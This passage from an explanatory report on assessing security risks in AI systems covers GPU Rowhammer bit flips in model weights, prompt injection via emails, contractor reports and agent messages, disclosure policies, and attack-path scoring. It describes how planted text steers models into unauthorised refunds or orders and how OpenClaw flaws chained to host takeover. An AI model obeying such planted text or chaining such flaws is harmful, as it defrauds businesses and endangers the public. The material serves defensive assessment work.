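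*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated this for the first time on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. The attack flipped only eight bits in the parts of the memory tested, but a single flip could ruin a model. The models were five well-known image classifiers whose parameters were stored as 16-bit numbers. Changing the highest exponent bit in one of these numbers from 0 to 1 multiplies an ordinary parameter by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655 and swamps the other values in the calculation.

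A flip in that position cut one classifier's accuracy from 80.3% to below 0.1%, and the other four did about as badly. Flips in less important positions changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The team tried up to 50 times per model and reported the worst result, but eight attempts on average were enough to eliminate nearly all of the accuracy.

The attacker needed to run programs on the same card as the victim, which can happen when a cloud company lets customers take turns on one card. The team also assumed that the card's error-correcting memory was off. This feature stores extra bits with the data so that the card can repair a single flipped bit, and Lin and colleagues found that it would stop their attack. Turning it on used about 6.5% of the memory, roughly 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes, and slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%.

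NVIDIA recommended error correction against Rowhammer in 2025, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, but that is no longer sufficient. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four related cards with error correction off, compared with 16 in the earlier work. At that rate, several flips sometimes fall in the same small block of memory, where the card can repair one flipped bit and detect two but may miss three.

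On an A6000 with error correction on, the newer attack caused about one unrepairable error an hour, and each one made the card unusable until somebody reset it. If a reset takes 20 minutes, the card is out of service for almost a quarter of the time. The team also used such errors to give an ordinary user's program full control of the host computer. They could test error correction only on the A6000, because the company that rented them the other three cards didn't let them switch it on. They found no bit flips on the newer cards they tried, or on those with other types of memory, including the HBM common in large data centres.

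The retailer should leave error correction on because it still repairs accidental single flips and stops the 2025 attack. An administrator can also watch for a sudden rise in the card's count of corrected errors, though Lin and colleagues warn that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand. For an affected card, the most dependable measure available now is probably to avoid sharing it with strangers. That removes outsiders' direct access, but a malicious model file or package on the retailer's own server could still use the flaw to take over the machine.

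NVIDIA issued a new notice in August 2026. OSG (2026), a network of research computing centres, told its members that the flaw has no CVE number, so scanners that look up CVE numbers won't report it. The assessor should check by hand which cards the company uses.

### Power, cooling and physical access

Older weaknesses of buildings apply to AI systems as much as to any other computers. The retailer's premises might produce these findings:

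| Weakness | What could follow | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The fuse box is unlocked and feeds every server | The assistant stops answering | A lock, and a second site or supply |
| One air conditioner cools the server room | The processors slow down, then shut off | A spare unit and a temperature alarm that rings somebody's phone |
| Visitors can enter the server room alone | Someone leaves with a disk of customer records | Escorts and encrypted disks |
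| All the robots store the same secret key | Someone who steals one robot can forge messages from all of them | A separate key for each robot, which staff can cancel |
| A warehouse camera hangs within reach | Someone covers the lens or puts a sticker on it | A higher mount and a daily comparison with a reference picture |

Cooling needs more attention than in an ordinary office, because graphics processors under constant load give off a lot of heat in a small space. If the air conditioner's controls are on the company network, an intruder could switch it off remotely. The assessor would record the exposed controls under software or communications, and any lack of a backup unit under the physical environment.

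For most of the entries, it matters little whether the cause is a thief, a flood or a cleaner who pulls out the wrong plug. Disk encryption is an exception, because it protects the records on a stolen disk. The retailer still needs a copy stored elsewhere to keep the assistant working without that disk.

A company that rents computers from a cloud provider can't inspect the electrical systems itself, but it can ask for an independent audit of the provider's buildings and find out whether its backup runs in the same building as its main system. It can also switch off its AI assistant on a quiet morning to test whether staff can still answer customers.

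## When a model's behaviour counts as a vulnerability

Findings about the model are easier to dispute than a finding such as an unlocked fuse box, which is plainly a weakness that whoever runs the building can fix. Suppose the assessor reports that a stranger's email can get the assistant to request a refund. The model's supplier replies that nothing is broken, because the model continues whatever text it receives, the email was part of that text, and no code failed.

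With conventional software, assessors can compare what the program does with what its developers meant it to do. The refund tool was meant to pay only the owner of an order, so the missing ownership check is a departure from that purpose. A trained model has no complete specification. Its developers choose examples and a measure of error, and training finds parameters that keep the error low. Nobody writes down the right response to every possible email, so the model can respond badly even if the programmers made no mistakes. *Securing AI*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that vulnerabilities in such models are often harder to identify precisely, though they can be easy to exploit.

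The vulnerability label can determine whether the flaw gets a public record, whether the person who found it gets paid, and whether the retailer waits for a repair or redesigns its assistant.

### Three answers

The broadest definition counts any behaviour that an attacker can exploit as a vulnerability, so no harm is left out of the register because people disagree about its cause. However, many photographs of undamaged parcels probably have a slightly altered version that the classifier gets wrong, so assessors could keep adding entries indefinitely. Retraining the classifier would close some entries and open others.

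Another answer is to treat the behaviour as an inherent property of the technology, which the owner has to contain because nobody can repair it. This is realistic about what a supplier can deliver, and it directs the retailer to controls it owns. But a supplier can also call a flaw inherent to avoid fixing it. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak even though language models remained open to planted instructions, so some flaws in a product can be fixed even when they result from an inherent property of the model.

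The narrowest definition counts a model's behaviour as a vulnerability only when it breaks a security boundary of the whole system, such as the rule that customers can't get refunds on other people's orders. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) supports this approach. It concludes that many risks are failures across boundaries rather than isolated failures of the model. These boundaries concern matters such as where data comes from and what authority a model is given. The retailer can test whether a boundary holds regardless of who built the model.

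However, a model can cause harm without anyone crossing a security boundary. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that a heater is safe to use in a bathroom, nobody has gained access to anything, but the customer may still be hurt. The narrow answer seems the most useful for a security register, provided that somebody at the retailer is also responsible for dangerous advice.

### Predisposing conditions

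If the assessor records only broken boundaries, the assessment has no separate entry for the model's susceptibility to planted instructions. SP 800-30, NIST's guide to risk assessments, includes a category that could cover it. A *predisposing condition* is a circumstance of an organisation, a system or its surroundings that makes a threat event, once it starts, more or less likely to end in harm. A building's location on a flood plain is one example. The location is distinct from both the flood itself and any fault in the building. The owner can't change it, but it is a good reason to put the servers upstairs.

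Applying the category to a language model extends the 2012 guide, but it fits well. The retailer could record once, as a condition, that the model may follow instructions in text it reads. It could then list the vulnerabilities that this condition makes worse, such as a refund tool that stays available while the model reads strangers' emails, or stored summaries that no longer show who wrote the original. Each of these vulnerabilities has a fix that someone can carry out.

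"Condition" risks becoming a label for problems nobody intends to work on. Models differ in how easily planted text steers them, so the retailer should retest the condition whenever it changes models rather than treat it as permanent.

### CVE, CWE and CVSS

Security staff share information about vulnerabilities through three public systems. *CVE* (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) assigns a number to each individual flaw in a product. *CWE* (Common Weakness Enumeration) names types of weakness, each of which may underlie many CVE records. *CVSS* (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) scores severity from 0 to 10. The first Langflow flaw, for example, is recorded as CVE-2025-3248, its weakness type is missing authentication, and its severity score is 9.8.

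All three work well for the code around a model. Trend Micro's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* sorts about 6,100 AI-related CVE records by system component. Machine learning frameworks account for 1,624, and tools and applications built on language models for 1,243, mostly familiar flaws such as code injection. Even the category "AI model security", with 876 records, covers the software that serves and checks models. Trend Micro sells security products and chose the categories itself, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

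MITRE added an entry for prompts, *CWE-1427*, to CWE in November 2024. It describes a product that builds prompts from outside data such that the model fails to distinguish users' input from the developer's directions. This definition places the fault in how the product builds the prompt, so MITRE does not have to call the model defective.

GCVE's entry *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* lists 19 CVE records, the newest from August 2026. That record concerns an Amazon tool for running commands, in which a prompt injection could bypass the consent step. An earlier record concerns a flaw in GitLab, a code management service, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. Both flaws broke a boundary that the product was supposed to enforce. This count doesn't show how common such flaws are, because the entry is new and whoever writes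 a record may classify the flaw under another type.

MITRE classifies the weakness as a kind of command injection, and some of its advice reflects this. It rates cleaning users' input as highly effective. In its first example, a program asks a model to compare two CWE entries, and an attacker types an extra instruction after one of the entry numbers. The fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits, which works because the program needs nothing else from the user. The retailer could restrict order numbers the same way, but customers need free text to describe a complaint.

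In another example, a developer puts a secret token in the model's instructions and tells the model not to reveal it. MITRE says that the added instruction significantly reduces the risk, then suggests leaving the secret out altogether. That is far safer, because a model can't repeat a token it never received. Catalogues still list few repairs of this kind. MITRE's separate catalogue of defences has a page on this weakness, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, but the page links no defensive technique to it.

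The fraudster's email may not even belong under this entry. MITRE warns that a different type may be needed when a prompt includes material from a third party that the product should not have trusted, as can happen when the injection arrives in a document. Two careful assessors could therefore classify the email differently.

The severity of this weakness is also hard to score, because its consequences are what MITRE calls "entirely contextual". The same susceptibility may produce an offensive sentence in one product and let an attacker run code in another. A CVSS score can therefore describe a flaw in the retailer's assistant, but not the susceptibility of the model inside it. Assessors can disagree even about a single product, as they did when they scored EchoLeak 9.3 and 7.5.

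The lack of a CVE record is weak evidence that a system is safe. Atlantic Council's *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI* reports that CVE and the US database linked to it are under severe strain, and that the institutions behind them were not designed for the cloud systems that AI runs on. GPUThor, for instance, has no CVE number.

### What companies accept as a vulnerability

When somebody reports a flaw, the company has to decide whether it counts as a vulnerability. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined AI companies' disclosure policies, which tell outsiders how to report a flaw and which kinds qualify. Of the 264 companies in the study, taken from product lists published by the market research firm Gartner, 96 had no public way to report a vulnerability, and only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities in a policy.

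The team divided the AI-related text of those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two researchers independently labelled a random 100 passages. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.816 out of a maximum of 1. One researcher then labelled the rest. The table shows how often the policies accepted or excluded some of the main kinds of report.

| Kind of report | Accepted | Excluded |
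|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, so "71% accept prompt injection" would mean ten of 14 mentions, not 71% of the 264 companies. Still, the pattern is fairly clear. Policies accept reports of a broken boundary, regardless of what broke it, but are much less likely to accept reports about a model's output. *Hallucination* is confident output that is false, and *jailbreaking* is wording a request so that a model ignores its developer's restrictions. Google excludes jailbreaking because it affects only the user's own session and may be infeasible to prevent completely.

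Eight companies excluded some AI reports because they showed too little impact, seven because the model was behaving as expected, and five because nobody could reproduce the behaviour reliably. The last is a poor reason when attackers can try again. Suppose a certain email has an independent 5% chance of obtaining a refund each time it is sent. An engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing no refund, while a fraudster who sends it 100 times has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one. The engineer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the problem at least once. MITRE therefore recommends running each test several times, and again for every new model.

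The policies show what companies promised up to August 2025, which may differ from what they fix. Another 115 companies had policies or contact points that didn't address AI vulnerabilities, but one of them, the coding-tool company Cursor, had patched a flaw that let a prompt injection run code. Reward payments also suggest that companies often treat AI flaws like ordinary ones. Of 33 reward programmes with public prices for AI vulnerabilities, 20 used the same scale as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

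Relying on security boundaries leaves out much of the reported harm. Piao and colleagues compared the policies with incidents in the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents, but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. The database relies on news reports and public submissions, so it probably over-represents embarrassing chatbot answers and under-represents flaws that companies fixed quietly.

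The retailer should ask its supplier in advance whether it accepts reports of prompt injection. If the supplier built its product on another company's model, the retailer also needs to know which company will handle the report. Piao and colleagues recommend that such suppliers either forward reports to the model's developer or name the developer and its policy.

### Could prompt injection go the way of SQL injection?

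David C considers it dangerous to compare prompt injection with SQL injection, because the comparison encourages developers to expect a similar cure. The history of SQL injection suggests that a seemingly permanent problem can become rare. He writes that researchers described it in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and websites seldom have the flaw now.

The fix for SQL injection is to separate instructions from data, and some processors enforce a similar separation by tagging memory according to its purpose. Language models have no such separation. David C argues that the usual defences, such as training a model to prioritise certain instructions, only add a distinction on top of a technology that has none built in.

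David C prefers to compare the model to a *confused deputy*, a program with special privileges that an attacker tricks into using them for the attacker. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable". Like nccdavid, he therefore wants designers to assume that an attacker can use every tool the model can call. If the retailer can't tolerate the risk that remains after it restricts those tools, a language model may be the wrong choice.

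The best reply is that developers can put the separation in the program around the model. David C points to this approach himself, and describes a 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and ETH, as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through design. For refunds, a simple design of this kind might work as follows:

1. A customer logs in, selects an order and asks for a refund. Ordinary code fixes the steps that will follow before any model reads the complaint.
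2. A model with no tools reads the complaint and chooses a reason from a short list, such as "damaged", "late" or "other".
3. The code rejects any answer that isn't on the list. It then checks that the order belongs to the customer and applies the refund rules.

Text in the complaint can't add a step or change who gets the money, because the code that controls those things never reads the complaint. This closely resembles the defence against SQL injection, in which the programmer sets the command before the user's data arrives. The customer can still lie about the parcel or trick the model into choosing "damaged", so the refund rules shouldn't depend on that answer alone.

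The design also limits what the assistant can do. If a manager tells it to read a supplier's email and do whatever the supplier asks, the program can't fix the assistant's actions in advance, because they depend on the email. It can only restrict them, for example by allowing changes to delivery dates but not to bank details. David C is probably right that nobody can make the model itself reliably separate instructions from data, but for a narrow task such as refunds, the retailer can build a system that doesn't need it to.

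### RAND's 31 classes

Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between the model and its surroundings in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a RAND report from July 2026. They start from the parts of a generative system, not from known attacks. They identify where and how weaknesses arise in the training data, the step that splits text into tokens, the transformer layers that do most of a language model's calculation, and the interfaces through which people use the system.

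This produced 31 classes of vulnerability. Most differ fundamentally from ordinary software flaws because they come from the data's make-up, from probabilistic learning, or from trade-offs in what the developers trained the model to do. These weaknesses can persist across versions of a model.

RAND assessed risk component by component and ranked training data highest overall. Poisoned or unverified data can introduce a weakness during development, which can spread to every product that uses the model. The interfaces are also major points of exposure, particularly the retrieval system and the *context window*, the text that a model can take into account at once. RAND recommends concentrating security work on these two as well as on training data.

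The experiments by Hu and colleagues give the ranking some support because their backdoor survived later training on clean data. But poisoning on that scale takes far more effort than emailing the retailer, and RAND's ranking is for generative systems in general. The retailer can do little about a supplier's old web data, so it should probably start with its inbox and its help folder.

RAND calls many of these vulnerabilities only "partially patchable". If a programmer adds an ownership check to the refund tool, requests for strangers' orders fail every time. Further training against planted instructions, however, might only reduce the success rate of a fraudster's email from 50% to 5%. He would then need 20 emails on average instead of two, which would make little difference if emails are free and nobody notices the failures. CSET adds that patches for machine learning often fix only part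 of the vulnerability and can be expensive or make the model perform worse.

Monitoring can make a partial repair much more valuable. Suppose the retailer blocks a sender after three failed attempts:

| Success rate of one email | Chance of a refund within three attempts |
|---|---|
| 50%, before the repair | 87.5% |
| 5%, after the repair | 14.3% |

The fraudster can open more accounts, but that takes effort and leaves traces. David C likewise expects attackers to refine an injection through repeated attempts, and recommends logging failed tool calls as an early warning. RAND also recommends better monitoring, along with architectural safeguards, checks on the origin of data, and tests that allow for random variation in a model's behaviour.

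An assessor shouldn't treat the number 31 as a measure of completeness, because the total depends on what a team examines and how finely it divides the material. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, reviewed 85 papers and arrived at 13 types in four layers of an AI agent. Both teams sorted by component. The review did so partly because researchers use attack names inconsistently, and it acknowledges that some attacks spread across several layers.

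### How much control the attacker gains

A list of components doesn't show what an attacker can make the system do. Pispa and Halunen (2024) include this in a three-part classification in *A Comprehensive Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Taxonomy*. The assessor first decides whether the vulnerability affects development, training or deployment, then identifies which of seven attributes it damages: accuracy, fairness, privacy, reliability, resiliency, robustness or safety. They leave out security because every security vulnerability damages it. Finally, the assessor places the effect on a seven-step scale, shown here with examples from the retailer.

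| Effect on the system | Example |
|---|---|
| It works correctly, or nearly so | The assistant reveals the internal title of a help article |
| It works at reduced capacity | Very long emails make its replies slow and expensive |
| It does nothing or becomes unavailable | A flood of emails stops all replies |
| It takes unintended actions within its normal limits, but the attacker can't choose them | It refunds the wrong orders at random |
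| It takes actions within its limits that the attacker chooses | It refunds the order that the fraudster names |
| It exceeds its limits, but the attacker can't direct it | It corrupts the customer database |
| It exceeds its limits under the attacker's direction | The attacker runs commands on the server |

Distinguishing directed from undirected effects helps separate a nuisance from a fraud. In one of Pispa and Halunen's examples, stickers make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. They class the effect as undirected, because the car won't necessarily accelerate to the speed on the sign. If stickers made a speed limit sign look like a stop sign, the effect would be directed, because the car would probably brake. Their scale is described as starting at zero, but the printed list starts at one, and the examples don't all use the same numbering. An assessor should therefore record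 a step's description instead of its number.

The phases are less helpful to a company that mostly buys its AI, because planted emails, altered photographs and copied models would all count as deployment problems, though the retailer needs different people to fix them. The taxonomy also counts accidentally unrepresentative training data as a vulnerability, even if no attacker is involved and no security boundary is broken.

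A higher step isn't always more severe. Pispa and Halunen point out that disabling a car's collision avoidance can be far worse than taking control of its entertainment system, even though taking control is four steps higher. They would like an equivalent of CVSS for AI but left it to later work. A conventional CVE record names the affected product, so a scorer can judge how severe the vulnerability is in that product. The same weakness in a model, however, can have very different consequences depending on the system that uses it.

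## Building the map and ranking the risks

An assessor can judge a weakness in a model only inside the system that uses it, so the findings from all five components have to go onto one map. The map shows who can reach each weakness and which weaknesses lead on to others. One way to build it takes nine steps:

1. List the parts of the system and sort them into the five components.
2. Draw how data moves between the parts, and mark each *trust boundary*, a place where something passes from one party's control to another's.
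3. List the specific weaknesses in each component.
4. List the actors, with their goals, access, knowledge and resources.
5. Mark which actor can reach which part.
6. Trace paths from each actor to each serious harm, across as many components as necessary.
7. Score the paths.
8. Choose controls, and work out what each would do to the score.
9. After any change to the system, repeat the steps that it affects.

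The sixth step depends on what counts as serious harm, so it helps to decide that before drawing the map. In *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems*, von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues (2024) describe a tool in which the user first states the system's purpose, its most important asset and the property of that asset that needs protection. They tried it with a law firm that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. The firm chose the confidentiality of customer data, which cut the tool's list of ten assets to four. The architect then focused on customer information and dropped the threats that arise only during a model's development, which left three threats.

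Narrowing the search this way saves a lot of time, but it can hide risks. The firm considered wrong letters less critical because an adviser would check each one. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the firm expected too much of that check.

### A drone that inspects power lines

Suppose an electricity company's drone photographs power lines. A model reads the photographs and contractors' written reports, then drafts work orders, such as replacing a particular pole's insulator. An engineer approves or rejects each order. The company pays contractors by the repair, so a dishonest one would profit from orders for unnecessary repairs. The worst outcome is an order that closes a case while a cracked insulator stays in place, because the insulator could start a fire.

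The drawing needs at least five trust boundaries: where the camera photographs a scene that anybody can alter, where the drone uploads its photographs to the company's server, where contractors submit reports through a website, where a supplier delivers the model, and where the model's draft reaches the engineer. The last is easy to leave out because the company owns both ends, but a draft can contain text that a contractor wrote.

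The developers of the open-source agent OpenClaw overlooked a boundary of this kind. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu explain in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) that the software stored messages from other agent sessions in the same form as messages from the user, so the receiving model couldn't tell them apart. The developers now label each message as coming from an outside user, another session or the system.

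The diagram should also include parts that the company never sees. Von der Assen and colleagues advise including the collection of training data even when a supplier did it, because otherwise part of the attack surface is missing.

With the parts and the actors listed, the assessor can fill in a grid:

| Component | Passer-by | Contractor | Network intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Can hang a sign where the drone will photograph it | Writes reports that the model reads | Can alter stored photographs and reports if the storage is badly protected |
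| Software | No reach | Can attach files that the company's program opens | Can exploit an unrepaired flaw in the server |
| Communications | Can jam the drone's radio link | Has a password for the report website | Can alter uploads if the server doesn't authenticate the drone |
| People | Can phone in a false hazard | Knows the engineer and can press for a quick approval | Can email the engineer under a manager's name |
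| Physical environment | Can reach the poles | Can enter the depot where the drone charges | No reach |

A filled cell shows only where to look for weaknesses. Under "contractor" and "data", the assessor might find that the model reads free text and that one contractor can file any number of reports. Under "contractor" and "people", the assessor might find that the approval screen shows the model's summary but not the photograph. The two "no reach" cells are testable claims, for instance by checking whether the depot's public lobby has a live network socket.

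The grid describes the situation before an attack starts. If the intruder steals a contractor's password, he also gains some of the contractor's access, so the assessor has to update the grid after each step of the attack path.

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), offers more exact terms for this. It divides an attacker's power over any asset into nine capabilities: four ways of reading it, four ways of writing to it, and the power to withhold it. The four ways of writing are changing the asset arbitrarily, changing it in limited ways, influencing it indirectly, and contributing to it without being able to read it.

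Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' main rule is that power over a part usually gives a weaker power over the whole, and a still weaker one over anything that depends on the whole. The contractor can make arbitrary changes to his own report, so he can contribute to the model's input, though he can't read the photographs in it. Through the input, he can influence the draft order. They consider the ability to contribute especially damaging in AI systems because prompt injection and some kinds of poisoning require nothing more.

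### Scoring one path

Suppose the dishonest contractor sends 40 reports with planted text. Each one misleads the model with probability 0.05, and the engineer misses a bad order with probability 0.3. A single report therefore succeeds with probability 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. If the attempts are independent:

chance of at least one bad order = 1 − (1 − 0.015)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

The same formula shows what each control would achieve:

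| Control | Chance per report | Chance of at least one bad order |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.015 | 0.45 |
| Halve the model's error rate | 0.0075 | 0.26 |
| Cut the engineer's misses to 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.18 |
| Do both | 0.0025 | 0.10 |
| Remove the contractor's reach | 0 | 0 |

The control that reduces the engineer's misses looks better than the one that reduces the model's errors only because it cuts her misses to a third, while the other cuts the model's errors in half. The two rates are multiplied together, so cutting either one by the same proportion would have the same effect, and the company could then pick the cheaper control.

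The company could remove the contractor's reach by replacing the free-text box with a form of fixed choices. That would close this path completely, but the company would lose any details the contractor notices that the form has no option for. The change also wouldn't keep the passer-by's sign out of the photographs.

The attempts in this example probably aren't independent. The table shows how much that could matter:

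| Situation | Chance of a bad order | The same, with the engineer's misses cut to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| All 40 reports use one wording, which either always fools the model or never does | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| The company suspends the contractor as soon as the engineer catches one bad order | 0.26 | 0.09 |

With a single wording, the average number of bad orders that get through is still 0.6, but they arrive together. Nineteen times out of 20 there are no bad orders, and the other time the engineer faces 40 and misses about 12. Making her more careful would cut those 12 to four but would hardly change the chance that at least one gets through. The third row is encouraging because a rule about suspending contractors costs very little and works as well here as halving the model's error rate.

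Other kinds of dependence help the attacker. A contractor who can see which orders the model drafts may learn from his failures. If after ten reports he finds a wording that fools the model half the time, his chance of at least one success rises above 0.99. The engineer's errors may also depend on the model's, since she may rely on the same report that misled the model. If she misses 60% of the bad orders that result, the chance in the first row rises from 0.45 to 0.70.

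The company would have to measure the 0.05 with a test, which gives only a rough value. If 10 of 200 test reports mislead the model, the true rate could plausibly be anything from about 2.5% to 9%, which puts the chance of a bad order between 0.26 and 0.67. The company can still compare controls, because halving the model's error rate lowers the risk at either end of that range.

### Other ways to score the path

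The 0.45 is the chance of harm once a contractor has decided to attack. It doesn't include how likely he is to attack or how much a bad order costs.

NIST's SP 800-30 separates the likelihood that an attack begins from the likelihood that it then causes harm, and combines both with the size of the harm. If the company expects one such attack every ten years, the chance of at least one bad order in a given year is about 0.045. The attack rate is the least reliable number in this calculation, for the reasons Johnston gives about predicting attackers.

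FAIR, a method for expressing risk in money, uses "vulnerability" to mean the probability that an attempt becomes a loss, which here is 0.015 per report. An assessor who combines a FAIR analysis with a map like this one should translate the word, because on the map it means a weakness that someone can repair.

Estimating losses in dollars makes it easier to decide whether a control is worth buying. Suppose a bad order wastes $8,000, and one in 100 also leaves a cracked insulator that starts a $5 million fire. A bad order then costs $58,000 on average, mostly because of the rare fire. With 0.6 bad orders per attack and one attack every ten years, the expected loss is $3,480 a year. Cutting the engineer's misses to 0.1 would reduce that loss by $2,320 a year, so a approval screen that achieves this is worth buying if it costs less than the reduction.

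Manadhata and Wing's measure is the ratio of an attacker's potential damage to his effort. If the 40 reports take the contractor 20 hours and cause $34,800 of damage on average, he does $1,740 of damage per hour. An intruder who needs 500 hours to break into the order system and do $600,000 of damage does $1,200 per hour. The measure ranks the reports first, although the intruder would do far more damage in total. It can be calculated without estimating how many people will try. But effort varies between attackers, and 500 hours would be too high for somebody who already has the right tools.

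Many companies will use a simpler method. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) multiplies likelihood by impact, each scored from 1 to 5. A product of 20 or more is critical, 12 to 19 is high, 6 to 11 is medium, and anything lower is low. Likelihood measures how easy the attack is, from 1 for an attack that needs significant resources and has no public tools to 5 for one that a beginner can carry out with automated tools.

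The contractor's path might get 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, for a score of 16, or high. A better approval screen wouldn't make it harder to plant text in a report, so on a strict reading of the scale, the score would stay at 16 even though the chance of a bad order fell from 0.45 to 0.18. The scale also gives a catastrophic attack a score of 5, or low, if it is difficult enough, the same as an easy attack with negligible effects.

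Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz tested their method on a sandboxed chatbot that read customers' emails. They tried 50 malicious prompts three times each. The attacks succeeded 80% of the time before they added defences and 15% afterwards, and the risk score fell from 20 (critical) to 10 (medium). Some of the rates can't be exact, since 85% of 30 attempts isn't a whole number. If attempts are independent, a 15% success rate gives somebody who sends ten emails an 80% chance of at least one success, so "medium" would be a fair rating only if something limits the number of attempts.

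von der Assen and colleagues replace the single score with a simulation. An expert gives a low and a high estimate for the number of events and for the loss from each, and states how confident they are in those limits. The program then draws 100,000 random combinations and shows the spread of total losses. For the law firm, the estimates for lost customers were up to five events in ten years, at 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each.

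The simulation's "pessimistic" result, which one run in five exceeded, was 2.67 million francs. This looks too high, because five events at the highest estimated loss come to only 2.5 million, and the firm had given those limits with 90% confidence. A simulation shows uncertainty better than a single score does, but somebody should check its output against a rough calculation by hand.

### The OpenClaw grid

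Suwansathit and colleagues built a much larger grid from 470 security advisories, or notices of flaws, filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April 2026. Its rows are ten attack surfaces, and its columns are six stages of an attack. Five of the stages come from ATT&CK: getting in, running code, stealing passwords or tokens, gaining more privileges, and doing harm. The team added the sixth, *context manipulation*, in which the attacker changes what the model reads so that the model itself chooses the actions the attacker wants.

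| Attack surface | Advisories in the February count | Advisories by mid-April |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway that connects the other parts | 40 | 121 |
| Messages arriving from chat services | 35 | 119 |
| Filter that decides which commands may run | 46 | 77 |
| Tools that the model calls | 40 | 69 |
| Container that isolates the agent's programs | 17 | 39 |
| Add-ons and skills | 7 | 28 |
| Text that the model reads | 5 | 11 |
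| Host computer's operating system | 0 | 3 |
| Connection to the model's provider | 0 | 2 |
| Messages between agents | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 190 | 470 |

A company that ranked its risks by the February count would have started with the command filter. By April the filter was third, and the gateway and the chat services together accounted for more than half of the advisories. The software was changing during those weeks and more researchers were examining it, so the counts partly record where people looked. The text that the model reads accounts for only 2.3% of the advisories, but planted text can start an attack that no command filter will recognise, because the model then asks for an action it has permission to take. (The paper's detailed sections still use some of the February figures, so the totals above are the ones to quote.)

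The rows also show that a control needs testing before an assessor relies on it. The command filter assessed each command by its text, and researchers found three unrelated ways to write a command that the filter classified as harmless but the computer executed as something else. A map that showed the filter as a barrier across every path to the host computer would have been wrong in three places because of this reliance on text.

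### Do component lists miss interactions?

Three of the OpenClaw flaws were worse in combination than their separate ratings of moderate or high suggest, because in sequence they led from a single tool call to control of the host computer. One let a caller choose the address that the gateway's messaging code connected to. Another let the model's tool calls choose an address for the agent to connect to, and because the agent sent its access token when it connected, whoever ran the server at that address could collect the token. The third let anyone with the token rewrite the list of approved commands.

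A list sorted by component could include all three flaws without showing that they combine. CVSS scores wouldn't show it either if the assessor scored each flaw separately. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe the same problem in AI systems generally, where the weaknesses that combine may be in different programs on different companies' machines, and nobody sees all of them.

Path tracing is the main answer to this objection. After each step, the assessor works out what the attacker can reach that he couldn't before. The stolen token joins the OpenClaw flaws, so an assessor who listed everything the token unlocks would probably have found the path. Checking every combination would take far too long, because 50 weaknesses can form 117,600 sequences of three. It's more practical to start from a serious harm, such as an approved order that leaves a cracked insulator in place, and work backwards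 through whatever could cause it.

This works only for connections that somebody has drawn. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a malicious OpenClaw add-on that presented an extra program as a requirement. The model passed the installation instructions on to the user, and a user who followed them would run the attacker's software. The command filter was not involved. A person takes the decisive step, and the OpenClaw grid has no row for people, which is a good argument for keeping them as a component.

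A harder version of the objection concerns attacks in which no part fails. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, imagine an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants text in a document that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant marks a serious incident as minor. Because the attacker has stolen no password and changed no database, an assessor who looks only for broken parts might find nothing to report.

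They propose to test whether an attacker can make the system behave in a way that defeats its purpose. To avoid counting every model error as a successful attack, they require a feasible route, stated assumptions about the attacker, observable behaviour, and an objective that the behaviour violates. Because a model may respond differently each time, they want reports to include the success rate and test conditions. For the drone, a finding might be that a contractor with an ordinary account got the model to draft an unneeded repair in 10 of 200 attempts.

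The map can include such attacks if it shows features as well as weaknesses. "The model reads contractors' text" is one of Johnston's roads. It needs no repair when considered alone, but the contractor's attack uses it. The objection therefore seems right about lists, but mostly doesn't apply to maps. It still holds for connections that nobody knows exist, because nobody can trace them.

Chains also affect the choice of controls. Repairing any one of the three OpenClaw flaws would have broken that path. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that such repairs aren't enough in general, because OpenClaw made trust decisions separately in many parts of its code. Thirteen advisories describe the same mistake in the code for different chat services, which recognised authorised senders by a name that any user could change. They argue that one shared check would have prevented all 13. When the same weakness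 appears in many places on a map, the assessor should look for a common cause before anyone starts individual repairs.

### Other ways to divide a system

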